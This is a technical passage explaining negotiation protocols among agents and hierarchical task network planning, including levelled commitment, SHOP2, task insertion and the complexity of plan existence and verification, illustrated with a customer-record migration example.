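*Negotiation Can be as Hard as Planning*, by Dunne and Chevaleyre, proves that the problem is PSPACE-complete when each deal moves one resource. Plan existence in classical planning is also PSPACE-complete, and the two problems have much the same form, with allocations as the states and deals as the actions. The paper proves the same result for one-for-one swaps, and for deciding whether the agents can reach an optimal allocation from a given start.

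Oddly, it is easier to decide whether the agents will always reach an optimum, wherever they start and whichever profitable deals they choose. One allocation where they get stuck, together with a better allocation, proves that they don't always reach one. An algorithm can check this proof quickly, because with $n$ agents and $m$ resources there are only $m(n-1)$ single transfers to try. The problem is complete for coNP, the class of problems in which every "no" answer has a proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time.

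These results depend on how the designer describes the agents' preferences. With fifty resources, a full list of an agent's values for every set of resources would have about $10^{15}$ entries, so an algorithm could take a very long time and still count as fast relative to its input. Dunne and his co-authors instead describe each agent's values by a short program that computes them. The results also concern the worst case, and the proofs use preferences that few real agents would have. Agents can keep trading without knowing where it will lead, as they did in Finland, but they may have trouble telling whether they are finished, because deciding whether any better allocation exists is NP-complete, again with only two agents.

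Single-task contracts always reach the optimum in the common case where the cost of a set of tasks is the sum of the costs of its members, because each task can move independently to the agent that does it at the lowest cost. Chevaleyre, Endriss and Maudet, in *Simple Negotiation Schemes for Agents with Simple Preferences*, looked for the classes of preferences that guarantee this. Twenty country exports would fit this case if each had its own machine and none affected the others. The earlier example doesn't fit because of the €6 charge for doing two exports. Once such charges for pairs of tasks are possible, Dunne and Chevaleyre list deciding whether single transfers always reach an optimum as already coNP-complete.

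### Bidding on several tasks at once

The price calculations so far assume a known set of tasks for each agent. But TRACONET keeps Smith's rule that an agent can have several binding bids open at once, so an agent often has to price one task while its bid on another is still pending.

Suppose A is now idle and two managers announce the two exports separately. A bids €1 for the European export and has to price the American one before it gets an answer. If it loses the first bid, the American export will cost it €5. If it wins, adding the American export will raise its total cost from €1 to €12, a marginal cost of €11. Sandholm calls the lowest possible marginal cost the opportunistic price and the highest the safe price. If A bids €5 and wins both exports, it receives €6 for work that costs €12. If it bids €11, it can't lose money, but it will probably lose the award to any other agent that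 can do the job for less.

The safe price is also slow to compute. With ten unsettled bids, the agent has to plan its work for each of $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible outcomes. In the tests, Sandholm's agents instead priced each delivery as if they would win none of their open bids, but they did check that their vehicles could handle every delivery if they won all of them. That check took longer as bids accumulated, and some agents fell behind on new announcements, so Sandholm had them ignore announcements older than a set limit.

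He also compared letting agents have several announcements and bids open at once with limiting each agent to one of each. With several open, costs fell faster per pass through the loop, but agents sometimes had to accept deliveries at a loss, which later trades partly recovered. With only one open, every agent's costs fell steadily, but over more passes.

An agent that can do only one job at a time has to consider capacity as well as price when it bids. If it reserves time for each bid, it may turn down other work and then win nothing, but if it doesn't, it may win more jobs than it can do. Schillo and colleagues named this the eager bidder problem in 2002. The table shows the trade-off for an agent with an independent 20% chance of winning each bid.

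| Open bids | Wins none | Wins one | Wins two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| 5 | 33% | 41% | 26% |
| 10 | 11% | 27% | 62% |

An agent that places one bid is usually left idle, while placing ten usually wins it more jobs than it can take, so it has to turn at least one down. Its chance of winning exactly one job is at most 41%, which it reaches with five bids.

Sandholm argues that letting the agent refuse an award, as Smith had considered, only passes the uncertainty to the manager, which would have to keep the delivery in its own routes until that agent confirmed. Meanwhile, the manager's other trades might change those routes and make the deal unprofitable. TRACONET instead sends messages telling losing bidders that they have lost, which Smith had avoided to save traffic. An agent then learns early which bids it may still have to honour, but it can still win two awards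 before it hears that it has lost any bid.

### Levelled commitment

Sandholm and Victor Lesser proposed a compromise between binding and non-binding contracts, called levelled commitment. Each contract sets a penalty for the manager and another for the contractor, and either side can withdraw at any time, without giving a reason, by paying its penalty to the other. Smith had let the manager terminate a contract without penalty but held the contractor to its bid, which was reasonable when all the nodes worked for the same owner. Between companies, a contractor would want compensation for the work it had turned down.

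Suppose A has won both exports at €1 and €5 and faces a loss of €6. If it withdraws from the European export, it gives up €1 in payment but saves €7 in costs, so it will withdraw if the penalty is below €6. The manager of the European export then has to hire B for €5, which is €4 more than it had agreed to pay A. With a penalty between €4 and €6, both A and the manager are better off than if A had kept the task. Below €4, A still withdraws, but the penalty doesn't cover the manager's extra cost. Above €6, A does both jobs at a total cost of €12, although A and B could have done them for €10 between them.

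The two sides have to agree on the penalty before they know any of this. They could instead write a contract that lists what should happen in each situation, but there may be too many situations to list, and one side often can't verify what has happened to the other. For example, a manager can't see A's other bids. With a penalty it doesn't need to, because A compares the penalty with its own costs and decides.

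An agent that wants to withdraw may also have a reason to wait, because if the other side withdraws first, the agent is free and collects a penalty instead of paying one. Both sides may therefore keep a contract that neither wants. Sandholm and Lesser accounted for this behaviour in a game-theoretic analysis and found that levelled commitment could still make both sides better off than binding contracts. It could also make some deals worthwhile that neither side would have accepted as binding contracts.

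The timing of a withdrawal from the record move matters as much as the penalty for it. If the converter withdraws before it starts, the record-moving agent loses some time and has to find a replacement. If it withdraws halfway through, it may leave a new database with half the customers in it, and a penalty large enough to hire another converter may not also cover the cleanup. The agents could agree on a penalty that rises as the work proceeds, but paying it would not restore a deleted copy of the records.

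## How does a hierarchical task network turn a task into actions?

An HTN planner divides the record move into parts and looks for an order in which agents can execute the resulting actions. Bidding can settle who does each part and at what price only after the move has been divided.

### Task networks, methods and solutions

A task network is a set of tasks with constraints on their order. The order can be partial. For instance, the export may have to come before the conversion, while two halves of the records can be processed in either order. Each method replaces a compound task with such a network. An HTN problem consists of actions, methods, an initial state and a task to accomplish. A solution is a network of primitive tasks that the methods can produce from that task and that an agent can execute in at least one permitted order.

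*On the Decidability of HTN Planning with Task Insertion* puts these definitions into a compact notation that researchers still use, for example in *Lose the Order, Keep the Hierarchy* (2026). A task network is a triple

$$tn = (T, \prec, \alpha),$$

where $T$ is a finite, non-empty set of tasks, $t \prec t'$ means that $t$ must come before $t'$, and $\alpha$ gives each task a name. Tasks and names are separate because the same job can occur twice. If an agent has to export the records on Friday and again on Monday, $T$ contains two tasks and $\alpha$ labels both "export".

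A method is a pair $(c, tn_m)$ of a compound task name and the network that can replace it. The whole problem is

$$P = (L, C, O, M, c_I, s_I).$$

Here $L$ is the set of facts, $C$ the compound task names, $O$ the primitive task names, $M$ the methods, $c_I$ the initial task and $s_I$ the initial state. Each name in $O$ has preconditions and effects, as in classical planning. A network $tn$ solves $P$ if it meets two conditions:

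- Methods from $M$, applied one after another, lead from the single task $c_I$ to $tn$.
- All tasks in $tn$ are primitive, and at least one sequence of them respects $\prec$ and is executable from $s_I$.

### Two methods for the conversion

So far the conversion has been a single action. Suppose instead that the new provider offers a bulk converter that reads only one format per run, and that the old provider changed its format, so the export file $R$ contains two formats. Half $A$ contains the million oldest customers, in the earlier format, and half $B$ contains the million newest, in the later format.

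| Compound task | Method | Subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| Move the records | Move | Export, convert $R$, check, switch over, delete, in that order |
| Convert batch $b$ | Bulk | Run the bulk converter on $b$ |
| Convert batch $b$ | Split | Split $b$, then convert each half, in either order |

The bulk converter can run only if the batch has a file and the formats in that file match. It puts the batch's records in the new copy. Splitting a batch also requires the batch's file, and it creates a file for each half. The check and the switch-over can run only when both halves are in the new copy.

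The split method is recursive, because converting a batch can lead to converting two smaller ones. Here the recursion has to end, since an agent can't split a single record. Halving two million records down to single records would involve 3,999,999 batches. Each needs its own task name in Geier and Bercher's notation, so practical planners let the author write the method once, with a variable for the batch.

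### What happens to the order

When a planner replaces task $t$ with a method's tasks $T'$, the new tasks inherit the constraints on $t$. Whatever had to come before $t$ must now come before every task in $T'$, and whatever had to come after $t$ must come after all of them. If $\prec_1$ is the old order and $\prec'$ the order within the method, the new order is

$$\begin{aligned}\prec_2 \;=\;& \{(x,y) \in\; \prec_1 \mid x \neq t,\ y \neq t\} \;\cup \prec' \\ &\cup \{(x,y) \mid x \prec_1 t,\ y \in T'\} \cup \{(x,y) \mid x \in T',\ t \prec_1 y\}.\end{aligned}$$

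The first set keeps the constraints between the other tasks and drops those that mention $t$, which no longer exists. (Geier and Bercher leave this detail to a footnote, while Alford, Bercher and Aha (2015), in *Tight Bounds for HTN Planning*, write it out.)

When the split method is used for $R$, the export must come before the split and both conversions, which must all come before the check, the switch-over and the deletion. The method itself puts the split before each conversion. Nothing sets the order of the two conversions, so an agent can convert either half first.

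Subtasks inherit ordering constraints at every level. Oates (2026) points out in *But It Was True When I Checked* that if $u \prec v$ holds at any stage, then every action that eventually comes out of $u$ precedes every action that comes out of $v$. If an agent breaks the check into a thousand comparisons, the deletion still has to wait for the last one. A missing constraint also affects every level below it. If the move also included a backup of the new database, and no constraint placed it after the conversion, the backup could run between the two halves of the conversion and contain only half the customers.

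### The record move, step by step

In the trace below, the planner works through the steps of the move in order and tries the bulk method first. In the state column, "file" means that a file for the batch exists, and "new" means that the batch's records are in the new copy. The table omits the facts about which formats match because they never change.

| Step | What the planner does | State afterwards |
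|---|---|---|
| 1 | Decomposes the move into its five parts | old copy |
| 2 | Applies export | old copy, file R |
| 3 | Decomposes "convert R" with the bulk method | old copy, file R |
| 4 | Fails to apply the bulk converter to R, because the formats don't match | old copy, file R |
| 5 | Returns to the choice in step 3 and uses the split method instead | old copy, file R |
| 6 | Applies split to R | old copy, files R, A, B |
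| 7 | Decomposes "convert A" with the bulk method | old copy, files R, A, B |
| 8 | Applies the bulk converter to A | old copy, files R, A, B, new A |
| 9 | Decomposes "convert B" with the bulk method | old copy, files R, A, B, new A |
| 10 | Applies the bulk converter to B | old copy, files R, A, B, new A, new B |
| 11 | Applies check | old copy, files R, A, B, new A, new B, checked |
| 12 | Applies switch over | old copy, files R, A, B, new A, new B, checked, applications on new copy |
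| 13 | Applies delete | files R, A, B, new A, new B, checked, applications on new copy |

The finished plan has seven actions: export, split, two bulk conversions, check, switch over and delete. Decomposing a task never changes the state, because it only determines what an agent will do.

Step 5 is called backtracking. It uses only computing time, because the planner calculates what each action would do and no records move until the plan is complete. If an agent instead carried out each action as soon as it was chosen, it could still recover from the failed conversion in step 4, but it couldn't return to a choice it made before the deletion.

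### Two ways to search

To find a plan, the planner can apply methods until only primitive tasks remain and then look for an executable sequence. The bulk method for $R$ gives a network of five actions with no executable order, while the split method gives the seven actions above, in a network that permits two orders.

A single partly ordered network can represent many sequences, which keeps the search compact. But the planner has little information about the state each task will start in, so it may finish a decomposition before it detects that an early choice could not work. If the planner can halve batches up to five times, there are 458,330 ways to decompose "convert R", and every one that runs the converter on a mixed batch fails.

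The alternative is progression, which the trace used. The planner works only on tasks that have no unfinished predecessor. It applies such a task if it is primitive and decomposes it if it is compound, so it always has the current state at hand. Höller, Bercher and colleagues (2020), in *HTN Planning as Heuristic Progression Search*, give the standard algorithm, which in recursive form looks like this:

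```
progress(state s, network tn, plan p):
    if tn is empty: return p
    for each task t in tn with no predecessor:
        if t is primitive and s meets its preconditions:
            r = progress(s after t, tn without t, p + t)
            if r is a plan: return r
        if t is compound:
            for each method m for t:
                r = progress(s, tn with t replaced by m's tasks, p)
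                if r is a plan: return r
    return failure
```

When a call fails, the planner returns to its most recent choice, which is how it gets from step 4 to step 5. This depth-first version can run forever even if a plan exists. Suppose "export" had a method that tests the connection and then calls "export" again. A planner that tried this method first would keep adding connection tests and never reach the method that exports anything. Höller and colleagues prove that a breadth-first version, which tries all shorter series of choices before longer ones, finds a plan whenever one exists.

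The standard algorithm also repeats work. It tries every available compound task as the next one to decompose, although this choice does not constrain the plan. Höller and colleagues give an example with two unordered compound tasks that each lead to one action. The same situation arises here once the planner has split $R$ and has only the bulk method left for each half. There are two possible plans, and an exhaustive search finds each three times. Their improved algorithm decomposes all the available compound tasks before it applies any action, and finds each plan once.

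### SHOP and SHOP2

The best-known progression planners are SHOP (Simple Hierarchical Ordered Planner) and its successor SHOP2. In SHOP, every method puts its subtasks in a fixed order, so there is always exactly one next task. Nau (1998) explains in *SHOP (Simple Hierarchical Ordered Planner)* that when the planner reaches a task, it has already planned everything before it, so the task's starting state is certain. This kept the program simple and allowed conditions that involve arithmetic or calls to other software.

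SHOP2 also allows partial orders, so a plan can alternate between the subtasks of different tasks. *SHOP2* (Nau, Au and colleagues, 2011) describes methods that have their own conditions, and one method can list several in the form "if this, do that, otherwise do something else". An author could therefore tell SHOP2 to use the bulk converter if the formats in a batch match and to split the batch otherwise. The planner would then never make the failed choice in step 3. Geier and Bercher's methods have no conditions, so the requirement has to go into the converter action, and nothing limits splitting to batches whose formats differ. A plan that splits a batch with matching formats is wasteful but still counts as a solution.

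When several tasks are under way, a method's condition can stop being true before the method's first action starts. In an example from Nau and colleagues, a planner has to send trucks for two packages, and the method for dispatching a truck requires one that is available. The method's first action reserves the truck. If the planner chose a truck for each package before reserving either, it could choose the same one for both. To prevent this, once SHOP2 has chosen a method, it works only on that method's subtasks until it reaches an action, so the condition still holds when that action starts.

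The Hierarchical Domain Definition Language (HDDL), which the International Planning Competition uses for HTN problems, is less strict than SHOP2. It makes checking a method's condition a separate step that comes some time before the method's other subtasks. Oates describes a robot that has to ship an order while an unrelated maintenance task closes and later reopens the loading bay. Under HDDL's rule, a valid plan can check that the bay is open, close it, and then load the order through the closed bay. In a small five-action model of this case, all 30 possible orderings are valid under HDDL's rule and 19 are valid under SHOP2's.

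The record move would have the same problem if another agent could add customers in a third format to half $A$ between the check on its formats and the conversion. Oates shows that a planner without method conditions can still enforce SHOP2's rule by adding two facts that act as a lock and keep unrelated actions from happening between the check and the step that follows it.

### Reaching the right state is not enough

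The plan for moving the records now leaves three files of customer data behind instead of one, because the split adds two half-files. Suppose an agent can delete files, and a planner adds three deletions to the end of the plan. The longer plan can be executed, and it gives the company everything it wanted while leaving less data exposed. But it isn't a solution, because no method produces those deletions.

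Geier and Bercher's planning problem specifies an initial task $c_I$ instead of the goal state used in classical planning. Bercher, Alford and Höller (2019), in *A Survey on Hierarchical Planning*, compare compound tasks to control rules, because the agent's aim is to perform those tasks in one of the permitted ways. A solution must therefore show how it was derived from the initial task. *SibylSat* (2024), which presents a planner for HTNs with a fixed order, requires a decomposition tree that records the method used for every compound task. In the record move, the tree links the conversion of half $A$ to "convert A", then to "convert R", and then to "move the records".

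Whether a planner should reject a plan that reaches the right state depends on what the methods are for. Höller and colleagues distinguish advice, which only helps a planner search, from what they call physics, which defines what behaviour is possible. If the split method is only advice about a quick way to convert records, rejecting a better plan is a loss. But if the company requires a check before every switch-over, the methods are there to rule out plans without one.

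The author can also use methods to require the missing clean-up. If the split method ended by deleting the two half-files, every split would include its own clean-up, however deeply the planner nested the splits. Höller and colleagues compare such patterns to matching opening and closing brackets. A hierarchy can easily express these patterns, which classical planning can't do in general.

### Missing and wrong methods

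An HTN planner can fail even when the available actions could complete the task. Suppose one customer record is damaged, and the bulk converter rejects any batch that contains it. The planner halves the batches until the damaged record is alone, finds that neither method works, and reports that there is no plan for the whole move. Even if an action could repair the record, the planner couldn't use it unless a method included it. Geier and Bercher cite a main criticism of HTN planning, that methods make an agent less flexible in situations the methods' author didn't foresee. With customer records, though, stopping to ask a person may be better than improvising.

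Wrong methods are more dangerous because the planner still returns a plan. Suppose someone writing a method forgets the constraint that the switch-over comes before the deletion, but still requires both to come after the check. The planner may then return a plan that deletes the old copy while the company's applications are still using it. None of the actions' preconditions prevents this. A proof that the planner is sound wouldn't reveal the mistake, because it guarantees only that the plan follows from the given methods and actions.

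SHOP's team wrote the descriptions of the problem domains for the 2000 planning competition by hand and made mistakes in two of them. According to Nau and colleagues, SHOP returned incorrect plans for some problems in those two domains, and the judges disqualified it from both. Georgievski and Aiello (2014), in *An Overview of Hierarchical Task Network Planning*, report a later dispute about whether giving a planner so much knowledge amounted to cheating. For SHOP2, the team wrote a program that translated the official action descriptions, which gave them a correct starting point, but they still had to add by hand the knowledge that made planning fast. SHOP2 won one of two awards for distinguished performance in 2002, so the approach works when the methods are right, whether a person writes them or, as some researchers now try, a language model does.

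### Task insertion

Task insertion relaxes the rule that every action must come from a method. The planner still has to decompose the initial task, but it may then add any primitive tasks and any further ordering constraints it likes. If $\to_D^*$ stands for a series of decompositions and $\to_I^*$ for a series of insertions, a network $tn_S$ is a solution if it is executable from $s_I$ and there is some network $tn_B$ with

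$$tn_I \to_D^* tn_B \to_I^* tn_S,$$

where $tn_I$ contains only the initial task. Geier and Bercher don't allow a planner to insert compound tasks, because it can get the same result by inserting the actions they would lead to.

With insertion, the planner can repair the damaged record before converting it, and the plan that deletes the three leftover files becomes a solution. The planner need not choose that plan, because the problem still has no goal that mentions the files.

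Insertion also weakens the methods as a safeguard. A planner could insert an extra switch-over right after the conversion, making the plan export, split, convert both halves, switch over, check, switch over again, delete. This plan contains every step from the methods in the right order, but the applications start using the new copy before anyone has checked it. Insertion means that the methods no longer limit what an agent may do and only specify the minimum it must do. A company that wants both flexibility and the safeguard has to make a successful check a precondition of every switch-over.

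## How hard is it to find a decomposition or to check one?

A planner can find a plan for the record move in thirteen steps, with one wrong choice. With other methods, the same procedure could run out of memory, however much it has, or search forever without establishing that there is no plan. Whether this happens depends mainly on whether a task can recur among its own subtasks, directly or indirectly, and whether the subtasks of different tasks can be interleaved.

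### A domino puzzle that no planner can always solve

Erol and colleagues proved that plan existence is undecidable by treating methods as the rules of a grammar. The rules of a context-free grammar replace symbols with strings of other symbols and letters until only letters remain. Methods replace compound tasks in the same way until only primitive tasks remain, so one recursive task can generate any string that a given grammar allows, and a second can do this for another grammar. Erol and colleagues showed how to build an HTN that has a plan exactly when the two grammars have a string in common, and no algorithm can always determine whether they do.

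Tang and Bercher (2026), in *Symmetries and Other Variations of “End-Recursive” HTN Problems*, give a shorter version of the proof. It goes back to the Post correspondence problem, which is a kind of domino puzzle. Each type of domino has one string on its top half and another on its bottom half, and the player has as many of each type as she likes. She has to lay at least one domino in a row so that the top halves spell the same string as the bottom halves. Take these two types:

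| Domino | Top half | Bottom half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | ab |
| 2 | ba | a |

Laying domino 1 and then domino 2 spells "aba" on both halves, so this puzzle has a solution. No algorithm can tell, for every set of dominoes, whether a solution exists.

The HTN for this puzzle starts with two compound tasks, "send" and "receive", with no order between them. "Send" generates the top halves and "receive" generates the bottom halves. Each task also adds the number of every domino it uses at the other end of its string, to make sure both use the same row of dominoes.

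| Step | What "send" has become | What "receive" has become |
|---|---|---|
| Use domino 1 | a, send, 1 | a, b, receive, 1 |
| Use domino 2 | a, b, a, send, 2, 1 | a, b, a, receive, 2, 1 |
| Stop | a, b, a, 2, 1 | a, b, a, 2, 1 |

Each symbol in the last row stands for an action that sends or receives that symbol through a slot, which holds one symbol at a time. Sending an "a" requires an empty slot and puts the "a" into it, and receiving an "a" requires an "a" in the slot and empties it. The slot must be empty at the end. An executable plan therefore has to receive each symbol right after sending it. This works only if the two strings match symbol by symbol, so a plan exists only if the puzzle has a solution. A planner that could always decide whether a plan exists could also decide every domino puzzle.

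The slot has only five possible states: empty, or holding one of four symbols. In classical planning, so few states would make the problem trivial. If a classical plan visits the same state twice, the planner can cut the steps in between, so it only has to consider plans that never repeat a state. Here the slot is empty after every symbol, but the planner can't cut the steps between two empty states, because the methods may not be able to produce the shorter string. An HTN can require an agent to go through the same state many times, and the unfinished tasks record how many.

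In Tang and Bercher's version, each method contains at most one compound task and one primitive task, in a fixed order, so a method such as "b, a, send, 2" becomes several smaller ones. The only freedom in ordering is that "send" and "receive" can alternate. If "send" had to finish first, it would get stuck at the second symbol because the slot would still be full.

Fixing the methods in advance doesn't make the problem decidable either. Erol and colleagues constructed a fixed set of methods and actions, with variables, that takes the grammar rules from the initial state. So even if a company never changes its library of methods, there might be no algorithm that decides for every starting situation whether a plan exists.

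The proof also counted against some researchers' view that the hierarchy was an "efficiency hack", which sped up planning but added nothing a classical planner couldn't express. Plan existence is decidable in classical planning but not in HTN planning, so no program can translate every HTN problem into a classical problem with the same plans.

### What recursion and order cost

Erol and colleagues had already found restrictions that make plan existence decidable, but some of their bounds were loose. For totally ordered HTNs without variables, for example, they showed only that the problem lies between PSPACE and EXPTIME. Alford and colleagues later closed these gaps. The table gives their results for HTNs without variables. All the decidable cases are complete for the class shown.

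| Recursion | Total order | Partial order |
|---|---|---|
| None | PSPACE | NEXPTIME |
| Tail recursion only | PSPACE | EXPSPACE |
| Arbitrary | EXPTIME | Undecidable |

In the tail-recursive case, a task can lead back to itself only through the last task of a method, which must come after all the method's other tasks. For example, a method for "export" that tests the connection and then calls "export" again is tail-recursive. *Barely Decidable Fragments of Planning* (Dekker and Behnke, 2024) gives an example that is not tail-recursive. To bury an object, an agent can either put it in the hole, or dig, bury the object deeper, and then cover it up. The recursive task is in the middle of the second method, so each round of digging adds a round of covering to do later.

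The record move belongs in the top row because its split method is not recursive, though it looks that way. Without variables, every batch has its own task name, and "convert R" leads only to "convert A" and "convert B", never back to "convert R". The move is in the partial-order column because an agent may convert the two halves in either order. The author could put it in the other column by requiring half $A$ to be converted first, which would lose nothing if a single agent does both conversions anyway.

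For totally ordered HTNs with arbitrary recursion, an algorithm can build a table that records, for each task and each pair of states, whether some decomposition of the task leads from the first state to the second. It starts with the actions, then combines entries according to the methods, and stops when a full pass adds nothing new. Five facts allow 32 states, so each task needs $32 \times 32 = 1{,}024$ entries. Fifty facts would require about $10^{30}$, which is why the running time is exponential. The algorithm depends on the total order because each task then runs without interruption and affects the others only through the state it leaves behind. With a partial order, another task can change the state while a task is running, so no such table can describe what a task does.

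Variables usually make planning harder by another exponential, relative to the length of the description. For example, planning with a totally ordered HTN without recursion goes from PSPACE to EXPSPACE. This is partly because variables make descriptions shorter, as in the split method. Alford and colleagues found that the increase is often smaller if the task names in the methods contain variables but no constants, which they say is common in practice.

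An author can place an HTN in the table before running a planner. A program can test for recursion in polynomial time by drawing an arrow from each compound task to the tasks in its methods and looking for cycles.

### Where the size comes from

An HTN can become very large without recursion. Suppose one method replaces task 1 with two copies of some action, another replaces task 2 with two copies of task 1, and so on up to task 10. These ten short methods turn task 10 into $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ copies of the action, and twenty such methods would produce more than a million. With variables, a method can also work as a counter. Alford and colleagues show that ten two-valued variables are enough for 1,024 doublings, and therefore $2^{1024}$ copies, a number with 309 digits.

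Doubling also explains why plan existence is as hard as classical planning even with a total order and no recursion. A classical planning problem with five facts has 32 states, so if it has a plan, it has one with at most 31 actions. Five doubling methods provide 32 places, each of which can hold any action or none, and a final action checks the goal. This HTN has a plan exactly when the classical problem does, and its description is only slightly longer.

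A planner with a total order can work through such an HTN without ever having much of it in memory. To calculate how much it needs, Alford and colleagues divide the task names into levels, which they call a stratification. Every task in a method must be on a lower level than the task it replaces, except that the last one may be on the same level. An HTN that allows such a division is tail-recursive. Let $k$ be the number of initial tasks, $r$ the number of tasks in the largest method, and $h$ the number of levels. During progression, the unfinished part of the network contains at most

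$$k \cdot r^h \quad \text{tasks under partial order, and} \quad k + r \cdot h \quad \text{under total order.}$$

If there is one initial task, each method has at most four tasks, and there are five levels, the limits are $4^5 = 1{,}024$ tasks and $1 + 4 \times 5 = 21$ tasks.

Under total order, the planner decomposes only the first task in its list and leaves the others whole. Replacing a task with up to four subtasks adds at most three to the list, so a planner that starts with one task has at most 16 in its list after five levels. Under partial order, the next action may have to come from deep inside any of the tasks, so the planner may have to decompose all of them. After five levels, it can have 1,024 tasks to choose from. The finished plan can have 1,024 actions in both cases, but only the partial-order planner may have to keep track of that many tasks at once.

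Alford and colleagues proved that planners can't avoid this growth in general. In their proof, one task writes out the successive contents of a computer's memory, one character at a time. Other tasks running alongside it each pick a character, count ahead to the same position in the next copy of the memory, and check that the computer's program permits the change. This works only because their steps can be interleaved with the writing task's. With $n$ doubling methods, the checking tasks can count up to $2^n$, so a small HTN can simulate a computer with an exponentially large memory. Deciding whether the HTN has a plan is therefore as hard as predicting what the computer will do.

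### One compound task at a time

The domino proof requires two compound tasks whose decompositions can alternate, so it does not apply if each network may contain only one compound task. The planner then never has to choose which task to decompose. Dekker and Behnke proved that plan existence is decidable under this restriction, though only barely.

The difficulty comes from the actions that each round leaves unfinished. Suppose "serve requests" has two methods. The first adds "open a connection", then "close the connection", along with another "serve requests" that has no fixed order relative to those two. The second ends the recursion. An agent could open a thousand connections before closing any of them. The state might only record whether some connection is open, but the unfinished "close" tasks form a counter with no upper limit.

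Dekker and Behnke show that HTNs of this kind can simulate Petri nets, a standard model of processes running in parallel. A Petri net has places that hold tokens and transitions that remove tokens from some places and add them to others. In the simulation, a token is a copy of the method's network in which one action is finished and its counterpart is still waiting. The reverse translation also works, so deciding whether a plan exists is essentially as hard as deciding whether a Petri net can get from one arrangement of tokens to another.

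That problem is complete for a class called ACKERMANN, which is far beyond those in the earlier primer. The class is named after the Ackermann function, which Dekker and Behnke define in steps, starting with $F_0(n) = n + 2$. $F_k(n)$ is the result of applying $F_{k-1}$ $n$ times, starting from the number $k$. The Ackermann function is $F_n(n)$. Its value is 3 for $n = 1$, 11 for $n = 2$, and a number with more than seven million digits for $n = 3$. An algorithm with such a running time always stops in theory, but in practice it would run too long for anyone to see it finish.

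Plan existence is only PSPACE-complete, the same as in classical planning, if the compound task must come last in every network. Researchers call HTNs with this restriction regular. All the actions from one round must be finished before the next begins, so unfinished tasks cannot accumulate.

*Computational Complexity of Planning for Recursive Primitive Task Networks* (Zhang and Bercher, 2025) restricts the problem further. Its HTNs have a single compound task with two methods, one that stops and one that does a fixed set of actions and repeats the task. If the compound task needn't come last, even this restricted problem is ACKERMANN-complete. If it must come last, the complexity depends on whether the problem also specifies a goal state.

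Without a goal, plan existence is NP-complete. The initial actions all come before the compound task, so if an agent can execute them, the planner can stop there, and if not, later rounds can't help. The only difficulty is finding an executable order for the initial actions. With a goal, the problem is PSPACE-complete again, which is surprising because every round contains exactly the same actions. In Zhang and Bercher's proof, each round contains every action of a classical planning problem, plus auxiliary actions that let one of them take effect and cancel the rest. The planner therefore chooses one action per round and can produce any classical plan by repeating rounds.

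The table covers HTNs in which each network has at most one compound task. It combines Dekker and Behnke's results with those of Tang and Bercher, who varied the position of that task.

| Position of the compound task | Plan existence |
|---|---|
| Last in every network | PSPACE-complete |
| First in every network | PSPACE-complete |
| Anywhere, in a fixed order with all other tasks | PSPACE-complete |
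| No fixed order required | ACKERMANN-complete |

For the second row, the planner can work backwards from the end of the plan. For the third, it works from both ends and divides the compound task only when no other tasks are left around it.

Tang and Bercher then allowed the initial network to contain several compound tasks in any order, while each method could still have only one. If the compound task comes last in every method, or first in every method, the problem stays in PSPACE. If some methods put it first and others put it last, the problem is undecidable. The domino puzzle requires both kinds of method because it adds letters at one end of a string and numbers at the other. Combining the two kinds can therefore remove any guarantee that the planner will stop.

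They also found that researchers had been using the word "regular" for two different things. In their main text, Erol and colleagues require only that the compound task have a fixed order relative to all the others, as in the third row. In a note in their table of results, Erol and colleagues require it to come last. Later papers adopted this narrower definition but cited the proof for the broader one. The complexity is the same for both.

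### The effect of task insertion

Task insertion lets a planner add actions that no method calls for. *On the Decidability of HTN Planning with Task Insertion* proves that this makes plan existence decidable, even with arbitrary recursion and partial order.

Insertion has this effect because recursion no longer adds anything essential. Suppose a task leads back to itself and contributes some actions on the way. The planner can skip the detour and insert the same actions directly, so it only has to consider decompositions in which no task leads back to itself. If methods have at most $b$ tasks and there are $c$ compound task names, such a decomposition yields at most $b^c$ actions. Between these, the planner inserts actions to get from one state to another, and it can cut out any inserted stretch that returns to an earlier state. With $f$ facts, a plan therefore needs at most about

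$$b^c\,(2^f + 1)$$

actions if one exists. For methods of four tasks, five compound tasks and five facts, this comes to 33,792.

In the domino puzzle, insertion would let the planner add any symbols missing from either string. This would remove the restriction that made the problem hard, which is that the strings must come from the dominoes. The same freedom lets a planner switch the company's applications over before the check.

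Geier and Bercher give EXPSPACE as an upper bound. The limit on plan length implies a slightly better bound, NEXPTIME, because an algorithm can guess a plan within that limit and its decomposition, then check both. Even so, the problem is decidable only in principle for large HTNs with no other restrictions.

### Checking a finished plan

To check a classical plan, a program only has to confirm that each action is possible in turn and that the final state meets the goal. An HTN plan must also be a permitted decomposition of the original task, so the program has to work out which task each action belongs to. Behnke, Höller and Biundo proved in 2015 that verifying HTN plans is NP-complete in general.

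Suppose two agents work on the same database, and the log lists their actions without saying who did what. Agent A should read once and then write. Agent B should read twice and then write. The log contains read, write, read, read, write. If a program attributes the first read to B, it gets stuck at the next entry, because neither agent is allowed to write yet. If it attributes the first read to A, the rest of the log fits. Trying both possibilities is quick with two agents, but with hundreds, the program may not get stuck until long after a wrong guess, and there may be too many combinations to try.

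In *A Structural Complexity Analysis of Hierarchical Task Network Planning*, Brand, Ganian and colleagues (2024) proved that this case is already NP-complete. Their networks contain no compound tasks, only separate chains of actions that can be interleaved. The networks use just two kinds of action, neither with preconditions or effects, so the difficulty comes entirely from matching the actions to the chains.

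The difficulty would disappear if the log recorded which task each action belongs to, because a program could then follow each chain separately. With compound tasks too, verifying a plan is hard only when the decomposition tree is missing. If the planner supplies the tree along with the plan, a program can check every method and ordering constraint in polynomial time.

Under total order, verification takes polynomial time even without the tree. A program can treat the methods as grammar rules and the plan as a sentence, then apply the standard parsing technique. The plan for the record move has seven actions, which form 28 unbroken stretches, from single actions up to the whole plan. If the author fixes the order of the two conversions, a program can start with the shortest stretches and record which tasks could have produced each one. It then combines neighbouring stretches according to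 the methods to determine whether "move the records" could have produced all seven actions. This technique fails under partial order because the actions of one task may be scattered across the plan.

Brand and colleagues looked for partial orders that keep plan verification easy. For networks of primitive tasks, verification takes polynomial time if the tasks form a single chain or have no ordering constraints. In the second case, a program only has to check that the plan is executable and contains each action the right number of times.

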